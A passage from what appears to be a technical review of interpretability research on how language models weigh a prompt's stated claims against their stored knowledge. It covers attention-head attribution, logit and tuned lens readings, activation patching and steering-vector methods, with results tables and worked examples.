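| OLMo 7B | 29.0 / 1.8 | 18.8 / 25.4 | 78.4 / 62.3 | 73.0 / 63.4 | 77.5 / 66.5 |
| Phi-2 | 31.8 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.5 | 34.3 / 0.0 | 44.7 / 43.7 | 53.4 / 50.2 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 14.1 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 43.2 | 67.8 / 51.6 | 71.8 / 63.5 |

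JuICE did best everywhere except after single sentences in OLMo, where PH3, the head-pruning method of Jin and colleagues, was slightly ahead. The one-run version selects its heads the same way, so the 3 to 21 point gap between the last two columns is a fair estimate of what the second run adds.

PH3 had already shown that stored capitals usually remain recoverable after a single false sentence, and JuICE extends this to passages. With JuICE, Llama-3 8B gave the true answer 84.7% of the time after a conflicting passage, compared with 78.7% when there was no conflict. JuICE edited at most 20 of the model's 1,024 heads, which suggests that the weak result in Llama 3.1 8B came partly from how Dotsinski and colleagues chose and edited heads. But the two models, though closely related, are not identical, and the prompts also differed.

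Rewording the prompts weakened the effect without removing it. On reworded single-sentence conflicts, JuICE raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy from 1.8% to 70.8%.

Li and colleagues also used JuICE to make models follow the context on five datasets. Llama-3 8B's average score rose from 43.4% to 66.8%, compared with 55.6% for PH3. Much of that gain came from the task they had used to choose the heads, proverbs with an altered ending, where accuracy rose from 24.5% to 75.4%. On NQ-Swap, which has more varied questions, the score rose only from 18.5% to 35.3%.

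Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tried JuICE on a different problem: contradictions within stored knowledge. They trained four models further on invented biographies, some of which gave two different universities or employers for the same person. Strengthening 30 heads for the answer the model had not chosen switched its output 84% to 99% of the time for the invented biographies, and 48% to 78% of the time for real people and events. JuICE beat the other methods they tried in every case but one.

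Many of the most important heads in that study contributed strongly to both answers. When Pham and colleagues removed these shared heads, only 5 to 14 heads per question remained on average. The overlap fits the finding that heads are not specific to one answer, although a head that promotes universities in general would also contribute to both. Pham and colleagues found no fixed set of heads that settled such conflicts across people, but they describe their search as coarse.

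### Heads that read, retrieve and recall

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues sort heads in instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B into an in-context group and a parametric group. They report that the groups are distinct enough to categorise reliably, which seems at first to contradict Li and colleagues.

Their method starts from the answer's logit and works backwards through the model, dividing the credit among the components at each layer. It therefore includes a head's indirect effects, which direct attribution leaves out. They compared each head's average credit when the model gave a false answer from an NQ-Swap passage with its average credit when the model gave the right answer with no passage. They called the 100 heads whose credit rose most with a passage in-context heads, and the 100 at the other end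 of the ranking parametric heads.

They then divided the in-context heads by which part of the prompt the credit traced back to. "Task heads" drew mainly on the question, and "retrieval heads" drew mainly on the answer in the passage. In Llama 3.1, the question mattered most in the middle layers and the answer in later ones.

They tested each group by making it act in an unrelated prompt:

- They saved the task heads' outputs while the model read a question, such as what someone's job was, and inserted them after a biography with no question. The models answered the missing question 88% to 95% of the time, compared with 8% to 18% when the outputs came from random heads.
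- They hid a poem's title in a biography and increased the retrieval heads' attention to it. The models copied the title 87% to 97% of the time, compared with 4% to 16% for random heads.
- They saved the parametric heads' outputs from a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about another. The models gave the first person's details 35% to 44% of the time, compared with 7% to 13% for random heads.

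The evidence for the parametric group is the weakest. The separation between the groups is also incomplete, because removing in-context heads from Llama 3.1 made it worse at answering questions asked without a passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest this happens because a model needs the task heads to understand the question, whichever source it answers from.

This could reconcile the Atlas with Li and colleagues' results. The Atlas describes what a head does, while Li and colleagues measured which answer the model favors more when a head is removed. A head that reads the question could help the model recall stored knowledge after a single false sentence and retrieve an answer from the text after a passage, so removing it would hurt a different answer in each case. L9H3 and L13H5 may be such heads, but nobody has checked.

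The Atlas also ranks heads on a continuous scale, averaged over many prompts, and picks out the extremes. It notes that some heads in between have no exclusive role. It counts only positive credit, so it would miss the suppressing effect of a head like L10H7. The real disagreement is therefore with the stronger idea that each head serves only one source. Jeripity Venkata describes even the original split by Jin and colleagues as based on heads' dominant functions, not exclusive ones.

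Averages may also hide changes within a single answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that the heads that retrieve information differ from one generated token to the next, and that a fixed set chosen by averaging is a poor substitute for them.

### The same heads after instruction training

Most of the studies that label heads use base models, while most people use models trained further to follow instructions. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on ParaConflict. They scored each head by its pull towards the stated answer ($c$) and towards the stored one ($m$):

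$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|}.$$

A score of 1 marks a pure context head and −1 a pure memory head. In each model family, only two or three heads had scores that changed sign between the base and instruction-trained versions.

Behaviour changed much more. After a single false sentence, the base models gave the stated answer on 65% to 87% of prompts, and the instruction-trained ones on 22% to 37%. After a false passage, every model gave it at least 88% of the time. Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction training mostly adjusts the strength of existing heads. Disabling the top five context heads lowered the rate of stated answers by 31 to 83 points in the base models and by 10 to 34 in the instruction-trained ones, which supports the claim that these heads matter in both versions. Disabling random heads from the later layers changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

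Pandere and colleagues found this stability when they gave two versions of a model identical prompts. They did not report whether a head keeps its role when a passage replaces a sentence, so their result is compatible with the reversals in Gemma-2b. Athletes' sports also made up 61% to 70% of their prompts, and only a minority involved places and languages, the answer types that caused Pythia's heads to switch.

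## Layer-by-layer readings: where context overtakes memory

Attribution divides a model's final preference for "London" over "Warsaw" among its attention heads. Researchers can also measure that preference after every layer to see when one answer starts to score higher than the other. In most such measurements, the change appears around the middle of the network or later. However, the usual method is unreliable in early layers, and few researchers have applied it to tests that require inference.

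### The gap between two answers

The usual method is the logit lens, which turns $h_\ell$, the last token's vector after layer $\ell$, into word probabilities with the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$P_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The gap between the answers at that layer is the log-probability of the stated answer minus that of the stored one:

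$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{London}) - \log P_\ell(\text{Warsaw}).$$

Suppose the lens gives "London" a probability of 2% and "Warsaw" 8% at layer 10. The gap is log(0.02/0.08), or about −1.4, so the stored answer, "Warsaw", leads. If at layer 25 they are 60% and 15%, the gap is +1.4 and the stated answer, "London", leads. The gap after the last layer is the model's actual preference. The gap does not show whether either answer is likely, since probabilities of 0.0002% and 0.0008% would also give −1.4.

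Fouilhé and colleagues measured this gap on the capitals prompts in all their models, averaging over 500 prompts per condition. Some prompts included 128 tokens of filler, and some used "is not London" instead of "is London". In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which heads in the upper layers bring the fact to the last token.

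On individual prompts, the two answers may separate at earlier layers than the averages suggest. If "London" scored much higher than "Warsaw" on half the prompts at some layer and much lower on the other half, the mean gap could still be close to zero.

*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), which examined how irrelevant text in the prompt leads Llama-3 to wrong answers, reports a clearer case of one answer overtaking another. When the model's answer followed the irrelevant text, candidates suggested by the question were ahead at first, but those suggested by the text had overtaken them by layer 24. Experiments with activation patching and blocked attention also supported the idea of two competing routes.

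### Ten steps about Max the lempus

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues looked for a similar change in a model reasoning step by step. They gave Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, six solved PrOntoQA puzzles followed by a new one about invented categories. They divided the model's written answer into ten subtasks, each requiring the model to choose one word.

| Subtask | Text so far ends with | Next word | Type |
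|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Let us think step by step." | Max | Deciding |
| 1 | "Max is" | lempus | Copying |
| 2 | "Max is lempus." | Lempus | Deciding |
| 3 | "Lempus is" | tumpus | Copying |
| 4 | "Lempus is tumpus." | Max | Deciding |
| 5 | "Max is" | tumpus | Inferring |
| 6 | "Max is tumpus." | Tumpus | Deciding |
| 7 | "Tumpus is" | bright | Copying |
| 8 | "Tumpus is bright." | Max | Deciding |
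| 9 | "Max is" | bright | Inferring |

Subtask 5 is the main inference because no premise states that Max is a tumpus. Subtask 9 is easier because the question, "True or false: Max is bright", contains the answer.

Dutta and colleagues found that the heads they had selected for inferring could handle all ten subtasks, although they had expected separate groups of heads for deciding, copying and inferring. Keeping between 361 and 549 of the model's 1,024 heads, depending on the subtask, preserved 88% to 100% of its correct answers.

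They next tested at which layers the model links related categories. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the vectors at two words and predicts whether the words have a positive relation ("lempuses are tumpuses"), a negative one ("lempuses are not red") or none. The test words did not appear in the training data, so the probe could not memorise them. Its accuracy was well above chance after the first layer, peaked between layers 10 and 15, and then declined. Adding solved puzzles to the prompt did not raise the peak.

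This suggests that heads in the first half of the network move information between related words. But the positive pairs came from the same sentence and the unrelated pairs from separate ontologies, so the probe may have partly detected which words appeared together. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information.

### The context-abidance score

To find the depth at which heads start to follow the prompt, Dutta and colleagues defined a context-abidance score. At each token $s_i$, they decoded a head's output with the unembedding matrix and took the top word, $\hat{s}_i$. They then checked whether $s_i$ followed by $\hat{s}_i$ occurs anywhere in the prompt. For head $k$ in layer $j$ and a prompt of $n$ tokens, the score is

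$$c_{j,k} = \frac{\text{number of tokens where the pair } (s_i, \hat{s}_i) \text{ occurs in the prompt}}{n}.$$

The table applies this to two invented heads and the sentence "Lempuses are tumpuses." For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

| Token | Head A's top word | In the prompt? | Head B's top word | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lempuses | are | Yes | are | Yes |
| are | not | No | tumpuses | Yes |
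| tumpuses | and | No | . | Yes |
| . | The | No | The | No |
| Score | | 1/4 | | 3/4 |

After "are", head B outputs "tumpuses", which must come from the prompt because the word was not in the model's training data. Head A outputs "not", a common word after "are". In Llama-2 7B, high scores appeared mainly after layer 16 in all ten subtasks. Dutta and colleagues concluded that the first half of the model relies on word associations from training and the second half on the prompt.

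The evidence for the second half is stronger. Head A gets a point for "are", a likely word after any plural noun, so even a head that ignores the prompt can score above zero. A low score is also ambiguous, because a meaningless top word counts as a miss just as "not" does. Early heads may therefore follow word associations from training, or they may write information that the unembedding matrix cannot decode.

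### Several routes to the same word

Dutta and colleagues also looked for heads that write the answer directly. They counted a head if decoding its output at the last token gave the subtask's answer as the top word. All of these heads were in layer 16 or later, and each subtask had several. This agrees with the context-abidance scores, but both results rely on the unembedding matrix and so would share its errors. The probes do not use that matrix, so their peak at layers 10 to 15 is more independent evidence of a change near the middle.

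They then traced where these heads got the answer:

1. For each head that writes the answer, find the token it attends to most.
2. Decode the vector at that token to see what information it holds.
3. Find the earlier heads that wrote that information there.
4. Repeat until the trace reaches the first layer or the first token.

In one puzzle, the model has written "Stella is impus. Impus is jompus. Stella is" and has to infer "jompus". Three attention heads wrote the start of that word at the last token. Of the earlier heads that fed into them, four had read it from the question and four from the reasoning the model had just written. The answer therefore came partly from the written steps and partly from the premises directly.

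Some routes began in the solved puzzles, where the same invented word could have a different meaning. The heads on these routes were mostly in the first half of the network, and later subtasks had fewer of them. Dutta and colleagues did not switch off any routes during the tracing because other heads tend to compensate. The traces therefore show which routes existed, but not how much the answer depended on each one.

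### What invented categories leave out

In a puzzle about lempuses, the model has no stored fact like "Warsaw" to override, so the change at layer 16 is from general word statistics to the prompt. To test an override, researchers would have to repeat the analysis on puzzles with false premises like "vertebrates are carnivores". Dutta and colleagues had such puzzles, but used them mainly to compute the average activations that replace a head's output in ablation.

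In their tests, Llama-2 7B got every step and the final answer right on 52.5% of the false puzzles but only 35.9% of the fictional ones. Saparov and He had found a slight difference in the other direction for InstructGPT. Real words may have been easier for Llama-2 to copy, because it splits the made-up word "lempus" into three tokens, but nobody tested this explanation.

The study also left out the MLP layers, which in most accounts are the main store of facts. Dutta and colleagues proposed future work to test whether the same transition occurs when those facts are involved.

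### After false examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied a conflict that does involve stored knowledge. They gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with consistently wrong labels. In a toy version, the prompt might label vegetables as "sport", so that it contains "tomato: sport" and the model has to label "beet". To follow the examples, the model has to work out which label in the prompt goes with vegetables, so the task tests more than simple repetition.

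With the logit lens, accuracy in early layers was similar whether the examples had correct or wrong labels. At what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, the two curves split. Accuracy continued to rise after correct examples but fell after wrong ones. For each model, the split came at about the same depth on almost all of the datasets:

| Model | Layers in the model | Where the curves split |
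|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 13 to 14 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 13 to 17 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-trained | 44 | 10 to 13 |

The split is near the middle in GPT-J and Llama-2 but well before it in the other two models, so the context can influence the model before the second half of its layers. These depths mark where the difference in accuracy reached half its final size, and the difference could keep growing afterwards.

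Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raised its average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when it was given wrong examples. Switching off only the attention heads in the later layers had almost the same effect, while switching off only the MLP layers barely changed accuracy. In GPT-NeoX, stopping early made much less difference (45.2% to 46.1%).

Halawi and colleagues then identified five heads in GPT-J that attend to and copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones, averaged over 14 datasets. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so the heads' role carried over to other topics.

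Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model had learned a new code in which "sport" means "vegetable" by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in a set of film reviews with "A" and "B". Accuracy still fell in the later layers, but early layers did better than chance only with the real words, apparently because they used the words' ordinary meanings before the examples overrode those meanings.

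*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reported a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, lens readings favoured the correct answer almost 100% of the time, with or without misleading labels. By layer 14, this had dropped to 0% with misleading labels and 49% in the control condition, so misleading labels cannot explain the whole fall. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) also reports that models resolve conflicting examples in the final layers.

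### When the right answer leads and then loses

Late layers do not always favour the context. *CoRect* (2026) applied the lens to 500 Natural Questions cases where the context conflicted with stored knowledge. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer. In 128 of those, it stayed first until the last layer. The paper calls this "parametric suppression" and attributes it to stored knowledge displacing the correct answer. Ortu and colleagues had earlier seen a milder version in GPT-2 small, where the last attention layer favoured the stored answer.

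However, a word that briefly ranks first in the lens may not be an answer the model has worked out, because a passage can make all its prominent names more likely for a few layers. To rule this out, one would need to know how often other names from the same passages also briefly rank first.

### What the logit lens can miss

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens can fail badly when middle layers encode words differently from the last layer. In the small open models BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the current input word in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, also an open model, the lens was biased towards some words over others until the very end of the network.

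In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found almost no sign of either the stated or the stored answer in the first 15 layers. About half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer. They suspected that the lens caused this pattern, at least in the early layers.

The 2023 paper introduced the tuned lens to address this problem. For each layer, the method trains a translation that converts the layer's vectors into the final layer's format before decoding them. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two methods on 204,800 tokens of text in a 12-layer model. The table shows how often the top word was correct, with layers counted from zero.

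| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The plain lens underestimated the early and middle layers, but the sharp rise in later layers remained after the correction. The late separation in Fouilhé and colleagues' curves is therefore probably not just an artefact of the lens. However, they did not use a tuned lens, so the exact depth of the separation could change with one.

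Switching from the plain lens to the tuned lens changed the readings substantially in one case. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examined how a model gets from "best" to "worst" after "the best of times". The relevant components were readable only at layers 9 to 11 with the plain lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens, and one component at layer 5 decoded to "opposite". The plain lens had missed the more abstract part of the computation, which matters most in an inference test.

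A trained translation could also introduce errors, for example by favouring common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) checked for this and concluded that the tuned lens's early readings did reflect what the layers contained. But both methods can only decode words, and *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked word. At an early layer, the prompt's claim about Poland might exist only as a link between two vectors, without making "London" more likely at the last token.

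### What patching adds

Activation patching avoids the decoding problem because the rest of the model processes the copied vector in the model's own format. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) used it on questions that require two to six lookups among invented facts, where the model writes down each intermediate result. For each step, the researchers altered one fact in the prompt, which changed the intermediate result and the final answer. They then tested whether copying activations from the altered version led the model to the altered answer.

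The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers. It disappeared by layer 20 of 36 in a 4-billion-parameter model and by layers 12 to 16 of 28 in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Similarly, when Zahedi and colleagues swapped "Russia" for "Japan", the swap stopped working at layer 22 of 34 because the information had already moved to later tokens.

The lens reading at the last token can therefore change in a late layer even if the model did the relevant work at other tokens much earlier. The lens curves show when the outcome becomes readable at the last token, while patching can show when information at an earlier token stops affecting that outcome. Because the lookup facts were invented, this experiment does not show whether a stored fact would delay the process.

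### False premises in syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used patching on prompts with false premises. One prompt was "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are". The valid completion is "blond", and the competing word is "people", which a model could get by repeating the first premise. They measured the difference between the two words' logits in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers.

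They began with letters in place of words ("All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are") and patched activations to find the heads involved. These heads worked in four stages:

1. Early copying heads promote B, because "A are" was followed by B in the first premise.
2. Induction heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 suppresses B.
4. Later heads carry C to the last token.

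At the last token, the push towards B began around layer 10, and the push towards C began around layer 14. The valid answer, C, therefore took over from B in the second half of the network, but B was copied from the first premise and was not a stored fact.

Kim and colleagues then tested the same heads on sentences with real words. Ablating them hurt performance whether the premises were true or false. When they ablated all the other heads instead, GPT-2 Medium recovered its performance with true premises but not with false ones. They attribute this to belief biases in other heads, but those heads were ablated in this test. A more direct reading is that the model needs some of them to reach a false conclusion. Bias could also have come from the MLP layers, which they did not ablate.

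Changing the subject, such as "pilots", gave more direct evidence of interference, because the subject should not affect the choice between "people" and "blond". The change made no difference on average with letters but reduced the gap by 0.66 with real words. The effect with real words varied widely between prompts.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested larger models on judging whether syllogisms were valid. Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 100% of valid arguments whose conclusions were true in the real world, but only 61% of those whose conclusions were false. With step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 99% and 93%.

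For each layer, researchers took the average of the last token's vectors when the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid". Adding or subtracting this difference in late layers reversed almost all the model's verdicts, but doing so in early layers reversed almost none. They built a second vector in the same way from the model's judgements about whether statements were true. In some late layers, this truth vector also reversed verdicts about validity, so the model's representations of truth and validity overlap there.

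These results show where the model encodes its verdict, but not necessarily where it handles the conflict between the premises and stored knowledge. The vectors come from the last token before the answer, so in late layers they may largely encode the choice between "valid" and "invalid". An early comparison of the premises could happen at other tokens, where this method would miss it. With step-by-step reasoning, the bias was much smaller but the overlap between truth and validity was about as large, so the overlap cannot fully explain the bias.

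Both syllogism studies put every premise in the prompt, but the Eiffel Tower question also requires the model to recall that the tower is in Paris. This recall may need to happen before the premise about Italy can affect the answer, and a reading taken only at the last token could miss that order.

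## Steering experiments: moving a model between context and memory

Bertolazzi and colleagues used steering to reverse a model's verdicts on syllogisms. Other researchers have used it to switch models between the answer stated in the context and the one stored in memory, in both directions and with a single vector per model. These results show that steering can control the choice, but not that an unsteered model chooses the same way, and tests of whether it does have had mixed results.

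### Building and applying a steering vector

Most steering vectors are the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts at one layer. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared questions on their own ("clean") with the same questions after a false passage ("conflict"):

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{clean}} - \bar{h}_{\text{conflict}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

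Here $h$ is the vector at the last token of a new prompt and $h'$ is the edited version. A positive $\alpha$ should push the model towards its stored answer, and a negative one towards the stated answer.

Suppose each vector has three numbers and the averages are (5, 1, 1) for the clean prompts and (1, 1, 4) for the conflict prompts. Then $v$ is (4, 0, −3). If the Poland prompt gives the vector (1, 2, 3), steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes it to (3, 2, 1.5), and steering with $\alpha = -0.5$ changes it to (−1, 2, 4.5). The second number stays the same because it is 1 in both averages, which makes the second number of $v$ zero.

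Researchers can also set the position along a direction instead of adding to it. They first scale $v$ to length 1, which gives $u$ = (0.8, 0, −0.6). The prompt's coordinate along this direction is $u \cdot h = -1$. To change the coordinate to a chosen value $c$, they compute

$$h' = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u.$$

With $c = 2$, the result is (3.4, 2, 1.2). Adding $v$ moves every prompt by the same amount, while this method moves every prompt to the same coordinate.

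The prompts used to build a steering vector affect both how well it works and what it encodes. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tested three models on four kinds of task and found that changing only the activations used to build the vector substantially changed how well steering worked. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour. If one prompt has a false passage before the question and the other has only the question, the vector may also encode the difference in length and the presence of any passage, true or false.

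### An instruction to use or ignore the context

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, avoided that problem by varying only an instruction. Each prompt made a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France, then told the model either to ignore the context or to use only the context, and then asked the question. Each prompt therefore had one correct answer. They scored models by pair accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly under both instructions.

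Researchers fine-tuned the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1 8B on 2,048 examples and searched for the layers that determine whether it answers from context or memory. While the model ran on a prompt with one instruction, they replaced the attention outputs at the prompt's last token with those from the prompt with the opposite instruction. Doing this at layers 12 to 16 of the model's 32 reliably switched the answer.

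Minder and colleagues tested whether those layers carried the answer itself or only a decision about which source to use by having the model translate its own middle-layer vectors into words. The stated answer remained improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that layers 12 to 16 write the decision and later layers act on it. Layer 24 seems to be one of these later layers, since patches meant to replace the stated or the stored answer with a different one failed unless they included it.

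They then trained a single direction at layer 16 so that copying only the coordinate along it from the prompt with the opposite instruction would make the model give the opposite answer. Finally, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate to 6 for context or −6 for memory. Pair accuracy was 83%, compared with 95% when the fine-tuned model received written instructions.

The same direction worked in the instruction-trained model before any fine-tuning on the task. Steering reached 73% pair accuracy in that model, much higher than written instructions did. In the base model, steering scored 0% without worked examples but did better than written instructions with ten examples. The direction therefore cannot be just a product of the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B and found similar directions. The settings that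 worked differed widely, and in Gemma they were −100 for memory and 150 for context.

Unlike most steering studies, this one included inference tests. In one prompt, London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London, and the model must name Tunis's country. In another, 5 is redefined as 9 and the model must compute (5 + 1)/2. Steering did about as well as or better than written instructions on these tests. But models were generally better at following the context when they could copy the answer from it. Minder and colleagues say it is still unclear how far a model can use a stated premise as a step in a longer chain of reasoning.

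### Steering with sparse features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, argued that changing a whole vector affects too many unrelated things. Their method, SpARE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i.$$

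Each $f_i$ is a feature, ideally with one meaning, $z_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features, and $b$ is a constant vector. SpARE works as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with a conflict, and separate those where it gave the stated answer from those where it gave the stored one.
2. Measure how well each feature's strength predicts which answer the model gave, and keep the most informative features.
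3. Label each of these as a context feature or a memory feature, depending on which answer it is stronger for, and record its average strength in that group.
4. To favour memory on a new prompt, weaken each context feature by up to its average strength and raise each memory feature to its average.

For example, if a context feature has strength 3 on the new prompt and an average of 2, the method removes 2. If a memory feature has strength 0.5 and an average of 2, it adds 1.5.

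On NQ-Swap, the dataset of passages with swapped names, SpARE raised the rate at which Llama-3 8B gave the answer stored in memory from 26.6% to 47.5%. When used to favour the answer stated in the passage, it raised that rate from 42.7% to 77.7%. Steering with plain activation differences reached 37.9% for stored answers and 51.9% for stated ones. Worked examples of the desired behaviour, with no internal edit, did almost as well as SpARE, at 43.7% and 73.4%.

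Both halves of the edit were necessary. Zhao and colleagues got worse results than without steering when they only added the desired features, and the model never gave either answer when they only removed the unwanted ones. They interpret the second result as evidence that the removal works, but an edit that damaged the model would have the same effect. They did not test SpARE on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

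### One vector per model

Lou and colleagues returned to the simpler mean difference, and tested it more widely. They built each vector from questions that the model answered correctly alone and in four paraphrases, but answered falsely after the passage. To choose a layer, they compared the two averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

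$$\cos(\bar{h}_{\text{clean}}, \bar{h}_{\text{conflict}}) = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{clean}} \cdot \bar{h}_{\text{conflict}}}{\|\bar{h}_{\text{clean}}\|\,\|\bar{h}_{\text{conflict}}\|}.$$

The value is 0.45 for the averages in the example above. They chose the layer with the lowest value, excluding the final layer. This was layer 10 in Llama-3.1 8B, 16 in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, and 21 in Qwen3-8B. They then edited only that layer, at the last token of the prompt. They later tried steering at each layer in turn, and it generally worked best near the chosen layer.

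The table compares their method with three others on NQ-Swap and MacNoise, another set of questions with altered passages. JuICE is the head-editing method that runs the model twice, and "learned direction" is Minder and colleagues' method. Each cell gives the percentage of stored answers when steering towards memory, then the percentage of stated answers when steering towards context. Outputs that mentioned both answers counted as neither.

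| Model and dataset | Unsteered | Mean difference | Learned direction | SpARE | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, NQ-Swap | 33.7 / 49.4 | 56.8 / 55.5 | 53.5 / 52.3 | 58.7 / 52.7 | 53.4 / 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 46.5 / 36.7 | 54.6 / 56.0 | 50.8 / 46.1 | 49.2 / 54.4 | 53.3 / 48.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B, NQ-Swap | 32.8 / 52.6 | 80.9 / 65.4 | 58.6 / 60.7 | 77.3 / 68.3 | 78.4 / 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Swap | 42.2 / 45.8 | 59.0 / 60.2 | 52.1 / 54.6 | 55.4 / 55.9 | 57.1 / 58.3 |
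| Llama-3.1 8B, MacNoise | 46.1 / 27.3 | 57.5 / 32.8 | 55.2 / 30.1 | 59.5 / 30.9 | 53.2 / 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MacNoise | 50.8 / 22.2 | 54.5 / 35.1 | 53.1 / 27.4 | 52.3 / 34.3 | 56.1 / 34.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B, MacNoise | 45.5 / 25.4 | 76.9 / 40.6 | 59.4 / 32.5 | 72.3 / 42.4 | 74.2 / 38.5 |
| Mistral 7B, MacNoise | 50.3 / 23.8 | 61.6 / 31.1 | 56.8 / 28.6 | 57.6 / 29.2 | 60.5 / 30.4 |

The mean difference raised the intended rate in all 16 comparisons, by 3.7 to 48.1 points. It had the best score in nine of them, but never by more than 2.7 points. SpARE scored best in four and JuICE in two. In the remaining comparison, Llama steered towards context on NQ-Swap, the paper marks its own 55.5% as the best result, but two methods outside this table did better. ContextFocus, another steering method, reached 56.8%, and CSKS reached 57.2%. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with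 Proxy Models* (2025) introduced CSKS, which controls a large model through small ones. PH3, which removes heads, scored below the mean difference in every comparison.

These rankings depend on the set-up. SpARE raised the rate of stated answers on NQ-Swap by 35 points when Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B, but by only 3.3 when Lou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B with different prompts and scoring. Where the vector is added also matters. In Gemma, adding it after the selected layer gave the stored answer 80.9% of the time, but adding it halfway through a layer, before the MLP, gave only 33.8%, about the same as no steering.

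At intermediate strengths, the output often mentioned both answers. In one example, a false passage dated the Ninja Turtles to 1999. Llama first answered "1999", then with some steering wrote that the first comic came out in 1984, not 1999, and with more steering answered "1984". Other answers did not move. Asked which continent the George V Coast belongs to, a model kept answering "Africa", as the passage claimed, at every strength tested. (The coast is in Antarctica.)

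### What the vector responds to

Lou and colleagues built two more vectors in the same way, one with passages that supported the true answer and one with irrelevant passages, to check whether the vector depends on a conflict or just on having a passage. The three vectors were similar, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.90. On ParaConflict, the conflict vector raised the share of stored answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the vector built from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0%. Most of the increase in that test therefore came from the general difference between having a passage and having none.

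The conflict made more difference when steering in the other direction. On ParaConflict, the conflict vector raised the share of stated answers from 81.7% to 96.5%, while the irrelevant-passage vector raised it only to 83.2%. On MacNoise, the share rose from 27.4% to 44.5% with the conflict vector and to 34.0% with the irrelevant-passage vector.

When the prompt contained no conflict, steering also made the models fail on between 2% and 19% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly, depending on the dataset and direction. Even steering towards memory could cause these failures. When the prompt did contain a conflict, strong steering of Llama towards memory reduced the number of valid outputs by 25% to 28% on three of four datasets.

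A vector built only on NQ-Swap also worked on other datasets, but unevenly. In Llama, it raised the share of stored answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact, a set of short altered facts. In Gemma, the share on CounterFact rose from 48.0% to 76.8%.

### Retrieval, long conversations and rules

Lou and colleagues also tried the NQ-Swap vector on seven benchmarks that require using information from the prompt. RGB contains deliberately false retrieved passages, and a model scores by giving the answer in the passage. CRAG uses web search results, which may be outdated or irrelevant. The next three contain questions about earlier parts of long conversations, and the last two test whether a model follows rules about the form of its output. The table gives scores before and after steering.

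| Benchmark | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
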